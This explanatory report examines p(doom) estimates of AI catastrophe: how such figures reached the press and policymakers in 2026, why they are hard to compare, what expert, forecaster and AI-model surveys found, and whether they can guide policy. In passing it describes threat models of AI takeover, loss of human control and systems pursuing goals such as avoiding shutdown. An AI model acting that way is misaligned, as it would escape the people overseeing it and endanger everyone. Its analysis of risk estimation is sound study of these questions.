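# Whether AI researchers should state p(doom) numbers to the press and policymakers

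## What a p(doom) figure is and how such figures reached the public

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. AI researchers have shared such figures among themselves for years. Since 2023 reporters and politicians have also asked for them, though some researchers decline to answer.

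The practice reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on the social platform X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in every kind of intellectual work.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). In the passages reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon said that his colleagues think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press while admitting to fear in private.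 He gave no probability in those passages. He also told a reporter, for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before his Anthropic equity vested and so gained nothing by talking up the company's value.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on the goals and values their developers intend. Hubinger wrote in reply to Coxon, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

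Hubinger qualified this in a post that Sky News reported and Gaydio republished, writing that "the risk from present models is low". He worries about a superintelligence arising through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build smarter versions of themselves, and he thinks this is happening faster than people at the labs had expected. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in his own thread that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks made clear he was speaking for himself and not for the company.

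Hubinger's sentence is more exact than most statements of its kind because it specifies an event (AI kills every human), a period (ten years) and whose estimate it is ("I personally"). It gives only a lower bound, however, so someone who thinks the chance is 11% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both agree with it. Some of this detail was soon lost. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the sentence correctly but a few lines later restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which shortens the period by about six years and probably confuses Hubinger's time horizon with Coxon's. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than".

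### What kind of number it is

A figure like Hubinger's is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 100% that expresses how strongly someone believes a thing will happen. A woman who comes home from a job interview and puts her chances at 70% is stating one. In print, such a number looks like a measured frequency, which comes from counting. An airline that reports losing one bag in 200 has counted bags, and anyone with the same records can check its figure.

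There is a standard way to give the job-seeker's 70% a definite meaning. Offer her a prize on one of two terms: she wins it if she gets the job, or she wins it if she draws a red ball from an urn of 70 red balls and 30 white. If she has no preference between the two, her subjective probability is 0.7. If she would rather have the urn, it is lower. By the same test, Hubinger holds that AI is more likely to kill everyone within a decade than a blind draw is to produce the single red ball from an urn of ten. (A prize that pays out on extinction is worth nothing to anyone, so here the urn can serve only as a comparison of likelihoods.)

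Subjective probabilities still have to obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance must give survival a 90% chance. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years must give it at least 10% within thirty, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Following these rules keeps a person's estimates consistent with each other but doesn't determine the right number, so two people can follow them perfectly and arrive at 1% and 90%.

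A person's probabilities are good if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. Suppose a weather forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain on many different days. If it rained on about one in ten of them, she is well calibrated at that level. If it rained on four in ten, she has been underestimating the chance of rain. The check needs many forecasts, since one wet day after a 10% forecast shows almost nothing. A p(doom) figure can't be checked this way, because it concerns an event that can happen at most once and that, if it is extinction, would leave nobody to record it.

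Some of the people who give these figures say openly that they are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave a range of 10 to 20% on CNN in August 2026. In the same interview he said, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described Hubinger's number as a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. On that reading, the speaker means roughly "I can't rule this out, and it is not remote", and the exact number adds little.

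The word "doom" is also used loosely. Scribner lists three meanings in use: literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and humanity's loss of control over society. Shendruk defines it as extinction alone. Few people define the term before giving a view, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers does. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) specifies that he means the probability of extinction by AI, excluding other causes.

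### From a web forum to the Senate

The term "p(doom)" probably first appeared in 2009, in a comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site about careful reasoning and AI risk. LessWrong readers, who often call themselves rationalists, and AI researchers adopted it because they already argued in probabilities and found it convenient. It stayed mostly within those circles until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

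Figures then started to appear in the general press. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported an interview in which Paul Christiano, who had run alignment research at OpenAI, gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead. He described a gradual process in which people deploy AI everywhere before the systems turn on them. In December of that year, Kevin Roose explained p(doom) to readers of *The New York Times*. By then officials were giving figures too. Lina Khan, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said 15%.

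The question came up in the US Senate the same month. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had spent the autumn running "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from invited experts. He had argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for the subject, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, dealt with long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". People in the room told Axios that Schumer began by asking every participant for their p(doom) (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). One of them called it "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely and that some people declined to give one.

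That account rests on unnamed sources, but Schumer confirmed to the reporter that the topic had come up. He would not give a figure of his own. The question does not appear in his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), in which he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and said the goal was not to cause panic. Afterwards he told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. Axios published none of the individual answers, so we know that a legislative leader wanted the numbers but not what he did with them.

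In 2026 a p(doom) figure entered official correspondence. The day after Hubinger's post, Darren Jones, who had served as chief secretary to the former British prime minister Keir Starmer, wrote to the current prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD. He called for a multinational treaty on AI and cited Hubinger's comments in support. Politicians in Washington have also raised the extinction warning without giving a percentage. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in Congress, according to an anniversary post of the same name (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, called his colleagues to a briefing on the technology's "extraordinary dangers".

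By the autumn, the economist and columnist Tim Harford was describing the term as "suddenly mainstream". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) traced this to Hubinger's post and introduced p(doom) as a number people make up when there are too many considerations to hold in mind.

### The best-known figures

The wording of these figures differs a good deal, but news reports tend to list them together as if they answered one question. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Hinton's 10 to 20% refers to human extinction within three decades, which makes it one of the few figures with both an event and a period. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) also quotes him at 10% over twenty years and, in a question-and-answer session in April 2024, at more than 50% with no period given.

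Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reported that he also gave a 75% chance of things going really well. Because the two figures add up to 100% and leave no room for a middling future, "badly" presumably covers much besides extinction.

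Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, co-wrote *The Problem* with Bensinger and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of AI risk. They give no percentage there, but they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. To get an overall p(doom), a reader would have to multiply the probability of extinction in that case by the chance that someone builds it that way. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic who founded the company AMI Labs, also gives no number.

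| Person | Figure | Event | Horizon | Where and when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | X, September 2026 | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | Undated | The Conversation |
| Geoffrey Hinton | More than 50% | "The existential threat" | None | Question session, April 2024 | Bensinger and colleagues |
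| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Interview with Axios, 2025 | Axios |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Not specified | None | Undated | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | None; extinction is "the expected outcome" | Human extinction, if someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | None | LessWrong, August 2025 | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Yann LeCun | None; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Not specified | None | X | Scribner |

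### Holding a number, publishing it and acting on it

People arguing about p(doom) often conflate three questions: whether a researcher should have such a number at all, whether the researcher should publish it, and whether policy should be based on it.

Whether to hold a p(doom) figure is a question of how to think. LeCun regards any such figure as a wild guess, and many people would agree, but he also ranks AI doom as less likely than nuclear war. A person who ranks a risk against enough others has narrowed its probability to a range, even if they never write the range down.

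A researcher who has a number can keep it private or give out a different one. Hinton offered 10% over twenty years as what he would say if he were advising governments, and called it "a reasonable number". He said he actually thought the risk was "more than 50%". The two remarks may date from different times and only the first specifies a time period, so they need not conflict, but the 10% sounds like a figure chosen with its audience in mind. Coxon complained about a similar gap, writing that senior people speak more mildly to the press than to each other.

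People can argue for policy without giving a p(doom) figure. Bensinger and colleagues ask governments for a rapid response based on their conditional claim. They also cite a one-sentence statement, signed by Hinton and many other senior researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither the claim nor the statement includes a probability.

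Officials who want to weigh a policy's costs against its benefits need to know how much it would lower the risk of extinction. Gowers supposes that mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%. If this means a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving is 0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion, or more than eight million lives. The saving is the same whether the risk started at 2% or at 40%, although the starting level limits how large a reduction is possible. A minister deciding on a treaty like the one Jones proposed could not work out how far the treaty would lower the risk from p(doom) alone, even if the figure were accurate.

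## Why two p(doom) figures are hard to compare, and what the surveys found

Besides the effect of a policy, a bare p(doom) figure such as "10%" leaves out which event the speaker has in mind, by when it would happen, what the speaker assumes about the pace of AI progress, and whether the number is a private view or a compromise with colleagues. Surveys remove some of this vagueness by asking many people the same written question, and their results give an idea of how much each omission matters.

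### Which event

Extinction, loss of control and mass death are different events. An AI system could take over the world's governments and armies while killing few people. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. A pandemic that terrorists designed with AI's help could kill a billion people but leave the survivors free to rebuild.

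In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) about two of these events. Some participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions. The AI experts' median probability was 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 12% for a global catastrophe, in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's people within a few years. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%. A reporter who compared the experts' catastrophe figure with the superforecasters' extinction figure would find a thirtyfold gap, but the gap is between five- and eightfold when both groups are compared on the same question.

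That remaining gap is a real disagreement, since everyone was answering the same question with the same deadline. The participants spent months trading arguments, but few changed their minds. According to Shendruk, individual answers on extinction ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group.

Other researchers use a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the death of a tenth of the world's population, which would be more than 800 million people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a "catastrophic" outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The paper was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

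### By what date

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger's similar figure is a stronger claim because it puts all of the risk within ten years. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could accept Nanda's estimate and reject Hubinger's.

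Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a much higher number. He wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is about a 50% chance "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. That sentence has no deadline either.

Readers can convert figures with different deadlines to the same period if the risk is the same every year. A 10% risk per decade then leaves a 90% chance of surviving each decade and a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% chance of surviving three. Hubinger's lower bound would become 27% over thirty years, well above the 10 to 20% that Hinton gave for that period. Hinton's range would become roughly 3.5 to 7% per decade.

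But few people who worry about AI think the risk is spread so evenly. If a speaker thinks most of the danger comes when someone first builds a superintelligence, and expects that within ten years, their ten-year and thirty-year figures should be almost the same. Converting one figure to the other therefore requires knowing when the speaker expects the danger to arrive.

### What the speaker assumes about AI and policy

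Suppose that AI can cause extinction only if someone builds a superintelligence. Anna puts the chance that someone builds one at 20%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 90%. Her p(doom) is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Ben puts the chance that someone builds one at 90%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 20%, so his p(doom) is also 18%.

Anna has good reason to support a ban on building superintelligence, while Ben has good reason to fund safety research instead. A measure that lowers the chance of anyone building a superintelligence by ten percentage points reduces Anna's p(doom) by nine points (0.1 × 0.9) and Ben's by only two (0.1 × 0.2). Safety research that makes a finished superintelligence ten points less likely to kill everyone reduces hers by two points and his by nine. Ben also has more to lose from a ban, because he sees a 72% chance that someone builds a superintelligence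 and humanity survives to get whatever benefits it brings, while Anna sees only a 2% chance.

An overall figure can also hide the effect of a policy. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 2% if the major powers sign a treaty on AI and at 18% if they don't, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Her overall p(doom) is the average, 10%. A legislator deciding whether to back the treaty needs to know about the 16-point gap, which can't be worked out from the 10%. A colleague who thinks a treaty would make no difference to the risk might also say 10%. If the treaty's chances rose to 75%, the researcher's overall figure would fall to 6%, even though she had learned nothing new about AI.

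Even the 16 points may overstate the treaty's effect. Governments might sign a treaty only after a frightening accident, which might also make companies more careful even without a treaty. Part of the gap would then be due to the accident. To isolate the treaty's effect, the legislator has to ask how the risk would change if governments signed it and everything else stayed the same.

Some researchers do attach conditions to their figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70% chance of human extinction within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. That is seven times Hubinger's lower bound, but Williams's overall figure would be 14% if he thought regulation or a slowdown was 80% likely and that either would remove the danger.

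The best evidence on how much such assumptions matter comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

Respondents to the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. They answered for two scenarios described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

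The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked AI models much the same question. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. At its launch in September, they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

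| Median forecast | Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts | No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models | No assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Experts' median estimate for a single event ranges from 0.08% to 10%, depending only on the deadline and the assumed pace of progress. A newspaper could accurately report either that experts put the risk below one in a thousand or that they put it at one in ten.

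The experts' written reasons partly explain why their estimates differed between the scenarios. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert also attributed a larger share of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario (about two-thirds) than in the slow one (roughly 30%).

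AIRO's figures are higher than the experts' at each date, although the four models' forecasts varied, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra) for 2050. Assuming faster growth in AI capabilities over the next six months than each model had predicted raised the forecast for 2030 by about 40%.

### Whether the number allows for other people's opinions

People who give a p(doom) figure seldom say whether it reflects only their own reasoning or also takes other people's views into account. Suppose a researcher's own arguments lead her to 50%, and she learns that equally well-informed colleagues say 5%. She has some reason to move towards them, so she could honestly report either 50% or the lower figure she believes after giving weight to their views.

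Hinton has given two figures, 10% for governments and more than 50% as his own view. The lower one could be an average of his view and his colleagues', or just a cautious number for officials. His quoted remarks fit either explanation.

The distinction matters most to anyone who combines several people's answers. If ten researchers have each moved their estimates towards the result of the same well-known survey, their ten figures provide little more evidence than one. AI models seem to show this effect in an extreme form. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

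The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time. Kauk concludes that the models are probably not making independent judgements and may "convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". Their 10% can't confirm AIRO's 12.3%, because these models had no web access and were asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, with no deadline. AIRO's figure counts only deaths up to 2100.

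### How the question is worded and who answers it

Kauk's question came from the largest survey of this kind. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe "disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. The models' mean estimate of 10.2% is above the researchers' median but below their mean.

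Other respondents got different versions of the question. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported inconsistent medians from the previous year's survey. The median was 10% for extinction or disempowerment because humans fail to control AI, but 5% for AI causing it in any way, which includes the first case and so can't be less probable. AI Impacts suggested that this might just be because different people answered the two questions, and many answers were near the divide between 5% and 10%. If so, a shift from 5% to 10% in such a survey may mean very little.

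Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded, according to its *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it. If many sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high. AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but the check could miss a difference between worried and unworried people within the same group.

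Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, without mentioning extinction. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

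Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts looked at why they disagree. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read the arguments.

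We can't infer a researcher's p(doom) from their views on policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A person could hold that view with a p(doom) of 2%, or solely because they are worried about job losses.

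### How figures change when people repeat them

Even a carefully worded estimate can lose its details once others quote it. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", and he gave no time period. In the post that launched AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and contrasted it with the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Amodei was talking about a broad class of bad futures and the experts about the death of a tenth of humanity, but the post presents the gap as a wild disagreement about one risk. The Institute specialises in exact forecasting questions, so if it can make this mistake, busy reporters probably will too.

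The institute has also had to correct how it reported its own results. In one LEAP question, experts estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched the rapid scenario. Their average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, since someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that most of them will. The institute changed the wording after readers objected (comment under *Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

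Press reports often change the deadline or the event that a figure refers to. Shendruk, for example, changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". Her table of well-known figures also puts Yudkowsky above 95% but omits the condition he attaches in *The Problem*, that someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Axios moved from "human extinction" to "AI catastrophe" within two sentences. Chivers (2026) is headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but it quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which some people might survive.

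### What a comparable statement would contain

A researcher could use LEAP's definitions so that others can compare her estimate. She might say that AI has a 5% chance of directly killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if it overtakes the best humans at everything by 2030, and a 1% chance if it remains an assistant. She would add that she thinks the first case is 40% likely and the second 60%, which makes her overall figure 2.6%. She would also say that these are her own estimates and that she hasn't adjusted them for colleagues who disagree.

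A legislator considering a treaty would need two more estimates from her, of the risk with and without the treaty, all else being equal. If she also fears that people might survive but permanently lose control to AI, she would have to give a separate probability for that, because her 2.6% counts only deaths.

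## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe can be reliable enough for policy

A researcher's probability of AI catastrophe can be wrong by a factor of a hundred even if she names the event, the deadline and every assumption behind it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think errors of that size are likely and that nobody could detect them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people can give probabilities to events that have never happened. They do not object to academics or companies making such forecasts, but they do object to governments using them to justify restrictions on AI.

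### Past cases, theory and judgment

One way to defend a probability is to point to past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from a reference class, such as other drivers in the same city. Choosing the class takes some intuition, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the insurer's estimate by only 20% or so. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. None of these includes anyone building a superintelligence or losing control of one, which are the events forecasters are most unsure about.

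A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an impact is a purely physical process. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and on what companies and governments do, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

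Even plentiful data don't always make an estimate reliable. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which deadlier attacks were rarer in a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. But the largest attacks in the data killed millions of times fewer people than extinction would, and a slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times lower.

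Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgment. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

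### Testing forecasters on rare events

People trust a weather forecaster without following her reasoning because she has a record of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can earn that kind of trust when forecasting extinction. They say that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting AI, and that ordinary scoring would not expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks.

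Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows the true probabilities but never reports a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. By their calculation, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better score than G under the logarithmic score, a common formula for grading forecasts, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common formula.

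The numbers are so large because the scoring rules penalize G very little for each exaggeration. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When G gives 1% to something that doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and its penalty for the same forecast is about 0.01. Chance variation on ordinary questions is far larger than either penalty.

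Two assumptions make the test harder than it needs to be. Narayanan and Kapoor spread the true probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, so F and G disagree on only one question in a hundred, and a one-in-a-million event almost never comes up. They also have F and G forecast different events, so one may score better just because its questions are easier. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either formula.

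A test would need far fewer events if all of them were very unlikely. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that are all close to impossible. Almost certainly none of them happens. If 1% were the right figure for each, the chance that none would happen would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so G's record looks suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call the overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable".

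This test would identify a forecaster who exaggerates every small risk, but it couldn't confirm anyone's p(doom). If none of 300 events forecast at 1% happens, 1% is probably too high, but the right figure could be one in a thousand or one in a million. Checking a forecast of one in a million would take about three million questions. The events also have to be unrelated, because 300 forecasts about banks failing in the same year are close to a single forecast about a financial crisis. And a forecaster who does well on coups, earthquakes and bank failures could still be badly wrong about AI.

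### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that p(doom) figures are generally too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor also blame scoring rules for biasing estimates upward. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. This argument is weaker. Suppose she is 90% confident in a theory on which the risk is 0.01% and gives the other 10% to a theory on which it is 10%. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%. That is about a hundred times the risk on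 the theory she favors, but it follows from the rules of probability and isn't a bias.

A more convincing source of exaggeration is what titotal calls "humility bias". Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. National security officials seem to make a similar mistake. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* analysed more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

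Other biases lead people to underestimate danger. They tend to assume that the future will resemble the present, and some avoid information that might frighten them. The format of a question can also have an enormous effect. titotal cites a survey of 912 college graduates in which the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked people from the same sample for a "1-in-X" chance, after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. The percentage format may have pushed answers up, or the lightning example may have pushed them down, so this result is stronger evidence that lay estimates are unstable than that they are too high.

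### Forecasters' track records

Governments would have a reason to prefer the best near-term forecasters' estimate of extinction risk if those forecasters agreed on one. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked this using the 38 XPT questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero.

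Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone using the XPT results to prefer the superforecasters' lower figures, arguing that subject experts usually forecast worse than trained generalists. The 2025 check doesn't support that advice. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI. Across four AI milestones, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to one of these outcomes, AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

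Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Always predicting "no extinction" would likewise have been right every time so far. Taking the median of many forecasts did improve accuracy, but a median can't remove an error that most of the group shares, and both groups had underestimated AI.

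Forecasters have continued to make the same error since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year.

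Some people who are very worried about AI made the opposite mistake and predicted faster progress than occurred. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become superintelligent during 2027. Their paper *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to 75%.

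Predicting AI progress is different from predicting catastrophe, because someone might have foreseen every one of these results and still expect companies to keep their systems under control. But the LEAP experts' median estimate of the risk for 2050 was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Anyone who expected slow progress and agrees that faster progress makes catastrophe more likely has some reason to raise their estimate.

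More debate seems unlikely to produce agreement on the probability of AI catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, and they agreed that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

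The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The two sides disagreed because they used different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap isn't typical, but the difference in starting points fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well.

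Much of this disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A government that accepted the sceptics' date would expect to have centuries to prepare.

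### What a government has to justify

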